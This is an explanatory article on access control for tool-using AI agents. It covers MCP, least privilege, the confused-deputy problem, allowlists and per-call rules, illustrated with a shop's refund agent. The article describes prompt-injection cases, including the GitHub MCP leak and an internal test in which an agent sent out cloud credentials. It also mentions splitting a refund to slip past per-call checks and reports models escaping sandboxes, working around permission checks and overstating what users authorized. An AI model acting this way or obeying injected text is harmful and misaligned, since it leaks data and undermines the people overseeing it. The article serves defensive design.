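# Access control for tool-using AI agents: allowlists, access tokens and limits on reach

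## How AI agents reach databases, services and payment systems

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses and makes tool calls to carry out a task. A tool call is a structured request by the model that other software executes outside the model, for instance to look up an order, send an email or pay someone. Access control for agents covers the mechanisms that determine which of those requests take effect. The databases, cloud platforms and payment companies at the far end mostly predate language models, and an agent gets into them the way any program does: software acting for it presents a credential, meaning a secret or signed object such as a password, an access token or an API key. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs.)

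The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agent applications to programs that offer tools and data. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 public MCP tools on 19,388 servers, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyze it and "action" tools that change something outside the model, such as a file or a bank balance. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over that period. Downloads are a rough proxy for use because they record installations rather than calls and miss servers that run remotely. Stein therefore considers the figures a better guide to what developers are trying out than to what companies run every day. Software development accounts for 90% of downloads, though tools for financial transactions are growing fast. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing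 MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, a fourfold rise within the year.

### The path of a tool call

For example, an online shop might have a support agent that reads orders, emails customers and issues refunds of up to $50. A customer writes that the mug in order 1182 arrived broken and asks for the $18 back. The refund then goes through five steps.

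1. The shop's application, the host program, sends the model the customer's message and a list of tool definitions. Each definition gives a name, a description in plain words and a schema, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The code behind the tool stays with the application.
2. The model's output contains a structured request, which names a tool and fills in its arguments.
3. The application reads the request and can refuse it. Otherwise it runs the matching code, which adds the shop's API key and sends a web request to the payment company.
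4. The payment company checks the key, moves the money and sends back a reply.
5. The application appends the reply to the conversation and sends the whole of it to the model again. The model can now request another tool, such as the one that emails the customer, or finish with an answer.

If the refund tool sits on an MCP server, the request reaches that server in the format of the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), shown here without its housekeeping fields:

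```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "1182", "amount": 18.00 }
  }
}
```

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same process for OpenAI's models. The model therefore doesn't need the API key, which is used only when the tool runs, in code the model never sees.

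Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, so the application usually receives the request and the result together, after the tool has run. A developer can switch such a tool on or off but usually cannot inspect each call before it happens.

By step 4 the refund looks like any other request from the shop, even though the customer asked for it, the model selected it, the application held the key and the payment company carried it out. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) trace much of the difficulty to this division of roles. Conventional applications tie permission to a logged-in user or a particular transaction, but an agent puts planning steps, retrieved documents and model-written arguments between the original request and the action. They propose deciding permission at each tool call instead of once,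 when the agent starts up with a broad credential.

In step 5, the reply enters the same text as the shop's instructions, which makes prompt injection possible (text placed in what a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction). Refusals also enter this text. Under the MCP specification, applications should pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct the request and retry. This is useful when a date is in the wrong format, but retrying is a problem when the error is that a refund exceeds $50. A model handling an $80 refund might next request two refunds of $40, and a check that looks at one call at a time would allow both.

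### Kinds of connection

An agent can reach the same data by different routes, and the route determines how much else it can reach. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can access the files in a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or a tool that runs code and holds API tokens.

The narrowest way to connect an agent to a service is a direct API call. A developer writes a function for one operation, and the model can request only that operation, even if the API key permits many others. The developer can narrow access further by following OpenAI's advice not to have the model fill in arguments that the application already has. For example, if a customer has picked an order from a menu, the model should call the refund function without an order number, and the application's code should supply it. OpenAI recommends this to make calls more reliable, but it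 is also good access control because it prevents the model from choosing the wrong order to refund.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server packages functions so that any compatible application can use them. Anthropic donated the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, in 2025, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. In the protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host is the application that contains the agent. It creates a separate client for each server, keeps the full conversation and handles permissions and consent. Each server receives only the context it needs and cannot inspect other servers. The model, however, has results from every server in the same context, so it can copy data from an order database into a call to an email server. The host is responsible for preventing that.

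Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers can be local or remote. The protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes two standard arrangements. The client either starts the server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it directly, or sends web requests to a network address. The source of the server's credentials depends on the arrangement. Under the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorization is optional, but a remote server that supports it should follow the standard's own procedure. A local server should take its credentials from its environment, which in practice means settings on the user's machine. Surapani and colleagues cite earlier research in which MCP servers frequently ran with broad access to the computer they were on, so a tool may be able to do much more than its description suggests.

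A shell tool gives an agent the command line of a computer and takes one argument, the text of a command. With a shell that has network access, an agent can start any installed program, contact any address the network allows and read any file its account can read, including files where someone left credentials. A limit inside a refund function does little if the agent also has such a shell and can find the payment key, because it can then send the same web request without using the function.

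An agent using a browser signed in as the user has no separate identity. The website receives the user's session and treats each click as the user's own, so the agent can do everything the user could do there. Rules are also hard to write. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) notes that browser agents work by clicks and keystrokes, and that a policy about clicks makes little sense because the same click may close a window or delete a project. The paper cites ceLLMate, a system that checks the web requests the clicks produce, where a deletion is recognizable.

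These broad connections are popular. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run arbitrary code, made up 14% of the tools in Stein's count but 45% of the downloads.

### Principals, permissions and the access matrix

Computer security had terms for these problems long before AI agents existed. A principal is a person, organization, agent or service whose authority counts in an access decision. Authentication is establishing who is making a request, and authorization is deciding whether that requester may perform a particular action on a particular resource. When the payment company matches the API key to the shop's account, it authenticates the shop. The key is of very little help in deciding whether to authorize an $18 refund to this customer for order 1182.

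An agent's request usually involves several principals. Surapani and colleagues arrange them in layers: the human user, the organization that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts and the services at the end. They treat the human user as the source of authority, so every layer below may do only what that person delegated. This suits a personal assistant. It fits the shop less well, because customers have no power to refund themselves and so cannot delegate it. That power comes from the shop, and the customer's message only prompts the agent to use it.

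The classic way to write down who may do what is the access matrix, which Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, set out for operating systems. Each row is a domain, a context in which a program runs with certain powers; for present purposes, a principal. Each column is an object that needs protecting. The entry A<sub>i,j</sub> lists the kinds of access that domain i has to object j. For part of the shop it might look like this:

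| | Orders | Customer email | Refunds | Refund limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | read | send | issue | |
| Support manager | read | send | issue | read, change |
| Warehouse system | read, update | | | |

An empty cell in the matrix means no access. In a real system nearly all the cells are empty, so nobody stores the whole matrix. Lampson described two more compact forms. A system can store the matrix by rows, giving each principal a list of capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets to particular objects. Or it can store it by columns, giving each object an access control list of the principals that may use it. Both forms are still in use: an access token that a program carries and presents is close to a capability, while the permissions on a database table are an access control list. Lampson's entries could also carry a flag that allowed the holder to copy an access right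 to another domain. He noted that without control over copying, a half-tested program could give away access at will. Agents that start other agents raise a similar concern.

The table can't express the $50 limit because its entries are plain words such as "read" and "issue", while the shop's rule depends on the amount, the order and the person asking. Lampson allowed for such rules by letting an object's owner attach a procedure that computes each requester's access. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a related arrangement called a protected subsystem, a set of programs that alone can touch certain data and that other programs can call only at fixed entry points. Its examples include a file that opens only in working hours and one that returns only an average. A refund function with the limit written into its code is a protected subsystem,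 as long as the agent has no other access to the payment key.

Saltzer and Schroeder also listed eight design principles, two of which appear in nearly all later work on agents. One is least privilege, which means that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to investigate when somebody misuses a privilege. They illustrate limited authority with a human airline reservation agent, who can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply but cannot print the passenger list. The shop's software agent needs similar limits. It should be able to open an order a customer asks about but not list all orders.

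The other principle is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The system must reliably identify the source of each request. Saved results of earlier checks are suspect because a permission may have been revoked since. MCP has moved toward this principle. Its July 2026 version dropped the connection-wide session (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and credentials count as part of each request. A server may list fewer tools for a caller with fewer rights, but it still has to check permission when a call arrives. Under the specification's guidance on shopping carts, a cart's identifier is "a name, not a capability", and the server should confirm on every call that the caller may use that cart. Order numbers should be treated the same way, since customers print, forward and mistype them.

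### Why an agent's needs are hard to list in advance

Least privilege requires that someone can specify what access a task needs. For an ordinary program, this is laborious but possible. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an Android app, whose developer selects permissions from a fixed set and shows them to the user at installation. An analyst can later read the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent has no such code to read, because it decides what to do while running, based on a request in ordinary language.

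One example is a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, to say that the work is finished. Once the task is known, the least privilege it requires is easy to state. The agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but may touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right to comment should lapse and the system has to work out new permissions. Clearing the agent's context first is secure but discards what the agent has learned, while keeping the context exposes the permission decision to other people's text on the page.

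An agent's task does not by itself determine what the agent is permitted to do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that has to write a report from confidential records. It can process the records on the user's own machine or send them to a hosted service. Both methods produce the report, but using the hosted service discloses the records to another company. A finished task is therefore no evidence that the agent stayed within its authority. The agent may also lack permission to use a tool for a particular purpose even if the tool is on its allowlist.

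Under this uncertainty, people tend to grant too much access. Microsoft describes a common sequence in which a team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. The work then expands to fixing the problems the agent finds, and the team adds broader permissions than it intended instead of redesigning the role. Permissions also combine. An agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository can connect data across all four and take actions that nobody approved as a whole, even though each permission may look harmless on its own.

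The argument is strongest for assistants that will attempt any task on a computer. A shop's support agent is closer to the Android app because it has only a handful of operations, which the shop can list in advance. Fixed permissions can cover those operations, but the order, customer and amount of money change with every conversation, so they need to be checked at the time of each call.

### What the refund agent may and may not do

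On that basis the shop can draw up its rules. The support agent should be able to:

- read an order when the customer who placed it writes in about it;
- email that customer, at the address on the order;
- refund up to $50 in total on any one order, never more than the customer paid, and only to the original means of payment;
- pass everything else to a member of staff.

It should not be able to:

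- search or export other customers' orders, or read full card numbers;
- email anyone else;
- send money to a new card or account;
- change prices, orders, the refund limit or its own permissions;
- reach the order database or the payment company except through its tools.

Writing "in total" rules out the two $40 refunds, but the refund tool must then keep a record of what the shop has already paid back on each order. A gift recipient who reports the broken mug still has to go to the staff, because the order belongs to the buyer, and so does a customer who has lost access to an old email address. The volume of refunds is a harder problem. If two hundred customers each reported a broken item in one afternoon and received $50, the shop would lose $10,000 without any call breaking a rule. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such accumulated effects among the main unsolved problems in agent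 authorization. The shop can at least cap the day's refunds at, say, $500 and have a person review any further requests.

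## Why a valid credential does not make an action authorized

The shop's API key contains none of those rules. The payment company would accept the key for an $800 refund on an order that arrived intact as readily as for a refund on the $18 mug. That a valid key can be used for a refund the shop doesn't want is an old problem in computer security.

### The compiler and the billing file

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

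Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about which language features people used to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a license to write anywhere in that directory. The billing records were in SYSX as well. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had a license to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

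Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want to put it there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and it became wrong when the compiler received its license, even though nobody had changed the code.

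He attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the license, and being unable to specify which one to use for a particular write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between them. This solved the problem with the billing file, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. By then the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

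### Ambient authority and capabilities

Ambient authority is permission that applies no matter which request prompted the action. The compiler's license was ambient because it covered both the statistics Tymshare wanted and the debugging output a user had directed to the billing file.

Access control lists tend to produce this situation because anyone can supply an object's name, while the permission belongs to the program that passes the name on. A capability, Lampson's unforgeable ticket, combines the name and the permission. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies another for the file that should receive the debugging output. A user who knows the billing file's name but has no capability for it cannot send the debugging output there.

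Hardy's capability systems usually turned out smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, because one mechanism replaced several, though he had feared that capabilities would fill most of the machine's storage. He was less positive about systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms. Some of these systems combined the disadvantages of both. Agents often work in similarly mixed environments, with a narrow access token for one service and an account-wide key for another.

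### The refund agent as a deputy

The shop's support agent also works for two parties, the shop and its customers. Suppose its order tool accepts any order number. A customer types 1128 instead of 1182 and asks where the parcel is going, and the agent replies with a stranger's address. The order database checked the agent's credential and found that the agent may read orders. The application could prevent this by giving the order tool a capability when the customer signs in, meaning a reference that works only for that customer's orders. A request for 1128 would then fail, whether the customer mistyped the number or was snooping.

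But a customer has far more influence over the agent than Tymshare's user had over the compiler. That user could only supply a file name to a program with fixed steps, while a customer's message can affect which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what arguments. If the message includes a paragraph written like a note from the shop's management approving a larger refund, the model may act on it. This is prompt injection, and capabilities alone don't prevent it. An agent that properly holds separate capabilities for the customer's order and the shop's refunds can still use the refund capability when the wrong person prompts it to.

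Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which outside text gets the agent to act with the user's authority. They recommend tracking who passed authority to whom and where each piece of content came from. Both records matter for an email inbox, because the agent needs permission to read it and almost anyone can write to it. So the check they propose at each tool call should also establish whether the content behind the request should be allowed to prompt it. An $800 refund that rests only on a customer's message would fail that check.

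### The argument for limiting access

The general argument runs as follows:

1. A language model reads instructions and data in one channel.
2. Outsiders write some of that data.
3. The agent acts with everything its credentials allow.
4. An outsider may therefore cause anything that the credentials allow.

The conclusion is about what can happen and leaves open how often it does. Each premise also needs some qualification.

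Models receive an operator's instructions and text from tools through a single channel, and Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that they cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. Developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions over text from tools, but Christodorescu and colleagues regard this training as a probabilistic barrier at best.

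Developers also can't train models to ignore every instruction they find in data, because agents need some of those instructions to do their work. An agent summarizing a GitLab issue may find that it depends on another issue and sensibly summarize both. A tool's documentation is also outside text, and the agent has to follow it to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with a web page that loads scripts from other sites. Browsers manage the danger because each script comes from a known address and runs under restrictions, but agents have no dependable equivalent.

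Outsiders can put text in front of the refund agent by design, since its job is to read customers' messages. They can also do so with an agent that only reconciles a company's own bank statements, because the people who send money write the reference lines on those statements. Vetting the connection doesn't keep such text out. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, points out that a connector to GitHub, the code-hosting service, can pass every malware check and still load a stranger's hostile text into the conversation.

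The claim that the agent acts with everything its credentials allow is fully true only of some agents. It holds for an agent that has a shell and can read the payment key, but not for one whose only route to the key is a refund function with a built-in limit. The shop can't change how models read text, and it can't answer customers without reading what they write. But it can limit what the agent can do with its credentials, and access control largely consists of setting such limits.

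### How well models resist

One objection is that models have become much better at ignoring injected instructions. The security firm Gray Swan tests this by measuring how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. Its results appear in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Anthropic's May 2026 article and Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1.

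| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100, with the attacker adapting | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% after 10, 4.8% after 15 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% after 10, 1.0% after 15 | Anthropic |

The improvement is large, although only the last two rows are directly comparable because the tests changed over time. The September figures look even better for an agent like the shop's. Attacks on Fable 5.1 through ordinary tools never succeeded in 15 attempts, while attacks on agents that operate a screen by mouse and keyboard succeeded 4.1% of the time. Other companies' models did much worse. Attacks on the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded in 9.2% of cases after 15 attempts, and attacks on most succeeded in between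 24% and 53%. A shop that relies on its model's resistance to attacks would have to reassess that protection whenever it changed models.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents the strongest form of the objection, reporting that Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. It also reports a 2.0% failure rate for the model after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's general test. By September the rate was 4.8%, on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

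Auto mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code, screens the agent's actions automatically. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 injection attempts against Anthropic's newest models in this mode, and none succeeded. Willison wrote in August 2026 that he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month Johann Rehberger, whom Willison (2026) counts among the most credible researchers in the field, got past auto mode in three or four of every five runs. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes Rehberger's samples as small.

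These results change the odds that an attack succeeds but not the size of the possible loss. If an attack works once in a thousand tries and the worst outcome is a $50 refund, it costs the shop an average of five cents a try. The shop probably loses more to customers who lie about breakages. If the same agent could pay out $100,000, the average would be $100 a try. Even if attacks rarely work on average, one particular message may work nearly every time, and its author can send it again.

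Willison argues that 99% is a failing grade in security because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. That standard is right for an agent that holds a company's cloud keys, but too strict for one that can lose no more than $50 at a time and $500 in a day. Only access limits can cap an agent's losses this way.

### When someone deceives the user

Gray Swan's tests place the hostile text in material that the agent reads during a task. In an internal exercise in February 2026, Anthropic instead delivered it through the user. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt with a friendly request to run it, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The agent sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

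These 25 runs all used the same prompt, so they don't give a general failure rate. The failures occurred because Anthropic's defenses inside the model depend on what the user intends, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. It concludes that only limits outside the model would have prevented the failures: a block on the outgoing request, and a boundary that kept the credential file out of the agent's reach.

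The exercise did not depend on the agent confusing data with instructions, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. The employee was allowed to use the cloud credentials but not to give them to a stranger. The agent received the employee's access without that restriction.

Staff later shared the prompt in the company's Slack workspace to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Staff then added a marker string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

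### A leak through GitHub

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) illustrates the whole argument with one case. The security company set up a GitHub account with several private repositories and one public repository, a project that anyone can read. It connected Anthropic's Claude Desktop application to the account through GitHub's official MCP server. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The company filed one containing instructions for an agent and then, acting as the account's owner, asked Claude to look at the open issues.

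Claude read the issue, gathered information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public one. The published details included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

The server had no bug, and its access to the private repositories was valid. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* attributes the exposure to the server's use of the user's own account, which had access to private projects. As at Tymshare, a stranger chose what to fetch, and someone else's permission made it possible.

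Invariant Labs recommends giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs and limiting it to one repository per session. An agent that has opened the public project's issues then can't open a private project in that session. However, the rule also prevents an agent from updating a library and the program that uses it in one session if they are in separate repositories. The demonstration used Claude 4 Opus. Newer models might well ignore that particular issue, but a credential for the whole account would still cover the private repositories.

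### Private data, untrusted content and outside communication

GitHub's server combined three conditions that Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, fetch the data and send it out. Willison advises removing at least one.

The reasoning is sound as a defense against data theft. Coding agents can often work without real private data, and Willison suggests that any credentials they can see should belong to test accounts with strict spending limits. He thinks outside communication is usually the easiest condition to remove. In June 2026 he welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT because it restricts outgoing requests with fixed rules that injected text cannot override. OpenAI's security chief said the mode reduces functionality somewhat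 and is not meant for everyone.

Outside communication is hard to remove completely. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval only to the user's own inbox, but those emails could contain images stored on outside websites. Opening an email sent a request to those sites, and the request could carry data. Claude's tool for reading web pages could open only addresses that came from the user, a search or a page it had already read. A researcher used links in pages to lead Claude through a series of addresses that spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links it found in pages. In another case, Claude Cowork uploaded a user's files to an attacker's account at a service on its list of approved destinations.

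Completely removing an agent's ability to communicate with outsiders only prevents data theft. The agent can still delete records or refund the wrong orders, and OpenAI cautions that injected text may still distort ChatGPT's answers in Lockdown Mode.

The refund agent has to read each customer's messages and send email, but the shop's rules on orders and email addresses limit the private data it can access. If the tools enforce those rules, the agent can disclose only that customer's own information.

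### Overreach without an attacker

An agent can exceed its authority without being deceived. A model that misreads order 1182 as 1128 will refund the wrong order with a valid key. Anthropic expects such mistakes to become rarer as models improve, but it also finds that more capable models are better at reaching a goal in ways nobody thought to forbid. Its models have escaped a sandbox, a restricted environment for running code, to finish an assigned task.

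Anthropic has measured this tendency in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping, so the rates in ordinary work should be much lower. The fall is encouraging, but suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier models, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

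Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1. It found that in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started other agents with permission checks switched off. The model sometimes overstated what the user had authorized. In these cases, it was trying to complete the user's task.

The argument for limits therefore holds even without outsiders or injected text, because a model sometimes misjudges what it is allowed to do and the credential works anyway.

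### The case for broad access

However, broad access makes agents more useful. Anthropic writes that by May 2026 Claude routinely had enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected a year earlier, and that its developers were more productive as a result. As agents take on work that once needed a whole team, restricting them means giving up more useful work. A coding agent without files, a shell and a network connection is of limited use, and someone who asks an agent to find the cause of an outage can't say beforehand which logs and settings it will need. Christodorescu and colleagues also see a trade-off between least privilege and performance. Willison, despite his warnings, says he gets enormous value from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible.

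This is a good reply to anyone who would grant permissions one file at a time, but a weaker one to the argument above, which allows an agent any access whose worst use the owner could tolerate. A firm outer limit can give an agent more freedom. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that blocked network access by default and confined changes to the user's project, the agent could work there largely without interruption, and permission requests fell by 84%. Anthropic also observes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than an agent that can change live data.

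The shop could apply this by giving a coding agent full control of a copy of its systems that contains invented customers and no credentials for the real systems. Fixing an outage is harder, because the copy may not have the fault. If it doesn't, the agent needs access to the live system, and the shop has to weigh an hour of lost sales against what the agent could destroy in that hour.

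## Allowlists of tools and rules on individual calls

The coarsest limit the shop can set on its support agent is a list of the tools the agent may use. An allowlist permits only what is on it, an arrangement known as denial by default. A blocklist permits everything except what is on it, so it fails when something new appears. If the payment company adds a payout tool to its server, an agent under a blocklist can use the tool until somebody blocks it, while an agent under an allowlist can't use it until somebody adds it. An allowlist also keeps out useful new tools, but the staff will notice when one is missing and can add it.

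An organization with many agents can keep a registry of approved MCP servers, listing each server's address, owner and reviewed version, and let agents connect only to those servers. Approving a whole server often grants too much access. A payment company's server may offer refunds, payouts and changes to bank details, while the shop needs only refunds, so the registry should list individual tools. Approval also covers only the software, so it would not have prevented the GitHub leak.

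Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege at five levels: which tools the agent can see (the only level a tool list controls), whether the current step needs the tool, what arguments the agent may supply, how much of the result it gets back, and how much authority a sub-agent receives.

### When an approved tool changes

The operator of a remote server can change a tool after the shop has approved it. A new description is risky because the model may follow instructions in it. New code is harder to notice because the tool's name, description and arguments can stay the same. For example, a currency converter could start forwarding its input to an advertising company. Zhou and Zhang argue that such a change creates a new disclosure, so the system should check again whether the existing permission covers it.

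The application can catch a changed description by storing the reviewed version and refusing the tool if its current description differs. In ETDI, one of the proposals in Zhou and Zhang's survey, the provider signs each version of a tool's definition together with the permissions the tool requires. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) keeps two catalogs. The agent reads one that may contain outsiders' descriptions, while the access checks use a reviewed one that only the host application can edit. A hostile description may still lead the model to propose a bad call, but it cannot change the check.

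None of this detects a change in the tool's code if its definition stays the same. The shop can run its own copy of the server, pinned to one version, which means installing security updates by hand, or it can limit the data the tool receives. For example, a currency converter that receives only an amount and two currency codes has no customer data to forward.

### Hiding a tool and refusing its calls

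An application can enforce its allowlist by leaving forbidden tools out of the definitions it sends to the model, or by refusing calls to them. Hiding a tool prevents many mistakes, since a model rarely requests a tool it has not seen. But the model may still produce the tool's name, for instance if injected text mentions it. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues therefore consider hiding a tool insufficient if it can still be called (*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, 2026). The application needs to refuse forbidden calls even if it also hides the tools.

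A simpler method is to show the model every tool and tell it which ones it may use. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares this with enforcement by a proxy that sits between the agent and its MCP servers. The proxy reads the agent's role from a signed token, returns only the tools that match the role, and checks the role again when the agent calls a tool.

Uppala built a registry of 507 tools and wrote 200 tasks in which the most relevant tool was outside the agent's role. Some tasks named the forbidden operation, some only implied it, some included a claim of senior rank, and some led up to the operation with a harmless request. The model had between 71 and 182 tools to choose from at a time. The table shows how often it selected a forbidden one.

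| Model | All tools visible, no instructions | All tools visible, permitted ones listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because a model can't select a tool that the proxy has removed. The figures for prompting probably overstate the danger, because Uppala required the models to call a tool every time. In a separate test, the models could decline, and 100 requests were impossible to satisfy with the permitted tools. With only the prompt to restrain them, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call in 99% of these cases, but Qwen made none in only 35%. All three models tested are small and well behind the best of 2026.

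The result still supports using the proxy, since an operator can't tell from a model's general ability how well it will follow a list. The proxy added a median of about 1.5 milliseconds and refused no permitted calls. Compared with prompting, it raised the success rate on ordinary tasks from 77.9% to 82.1% for Llama but lowered it from 60.7% to 48.6% for Qwen.

### Showing risky tools only when a task needs them

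A fixed list that includes a refund tool gives the agent that tool even while it answers a question about delivery times. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) describes a method that rebuilds the list at every step. Each tool has a record of what it needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorization it requires. The model is given a risky tool only if the tool is on a path to the goal and the authorization is already in place. An agent summarizing an email is never given the tool for sending one. If the task is to reply, the agent gets the sending tool once a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

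When several paths lead to the goal, the system picks the one with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

Reading counts as risk 0, a reversible change as 1, and an irreversible or outwardly visible action, such as a deletion or payment, as 4. The operator sets λ according to how much caution the job needs. At the default of 2, a deletion scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the system would instead choose a path of up to eight read-only steps if one achieved the same goal.

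On the paper's own benchmark, unauthorized exposure of high-risk tools fell to zero, as did the targeted high-risk calls that injected text tried to cause. Tasks that needed authorization still finished, and tests with seven hosted models showed the same pattern. The protection failed when injected text could forge the authorization. In the email example, the confirmation has to come from verified message data or the user, because anyone can write "recipient confirmed" in an email.

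The method also doesn't stop the model from passing bad arguments to a tool once the tool is visible. When a customer needs a refund, the refund tool appears, and the model can still enter the wrong amount.

### Why a tool's name is too coarse

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a $100 bill from a company called BillPay. The agent needs `send_money(recipient, amount)`, so the tool is on its allowlist. If text on a web page the agent reads leads the model to substitute another account for BillPay's, the agent calls a permitted tool with the correct amount but pays a thief. Li and colleagues call this within-tool hijacking.

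*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common software for building agents, namely LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools exist, but by default they do not authorize each call based on its actual arguments. A developer can therefore do everything the software requires without restricting the recipient.

### A rule for the refund agent

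The refund request shown earlier contains only an order number and an amount, because the shop's code always pays the original card. But suppose that the payment company's refund tool requires a recipient. The shop then needs a rule such as this one:

```
allow issue_refund(order, recipient, amount) when
    order belongs to the signed-in customer
    recipient = payment method recorded for the order
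    amount > 0
    amount + earlier refunds on the order <= min($50, price paid)
refuse every other call
```

The customer with the broken mug paid $18 for order 1182 and has not received a refund. The model might propose a refund to the card on the order, or to a new card whose number the customer typed into the chat.

| Condition | $18 to the original card | $18 to a new card |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1182 belongs to the customer | yes | yes |
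| Recipient matches the order | yes | no |
| Amount is above zero | yes | yes |
| $18 + $0 ≤ min($50, $18) | yes | yes |
| Decision | allow | refuse |

The customer may have a good reason for wanting the new card, such as having lost the old one. Staff can deal with that.

The rule works only if the customer's identity, the recorded card and the earlier refunds come from the shop's own systems. If the model supplied them, it could make any refund pass. If two refund calls arrive together, both could also be checked before either refund is recorded. To prevent this, the system has to check each call and reserve the money in one indivisible step, as Zhou and Zhang recommend for any shared limit.

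### Rules that a model writes for each task

The shop can write its rule once because the job stays the same. A personal assistant might book a flight in the morning and sort email in the afternoon, and nobody wants to write rules for each request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes them.

A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum, a list of values or a text pattern. Ordinary code checks every call against the rules. Prohibitions take precedence, and a call that matches no rule fails. The agent then gets an error message with the reason and can try something else.

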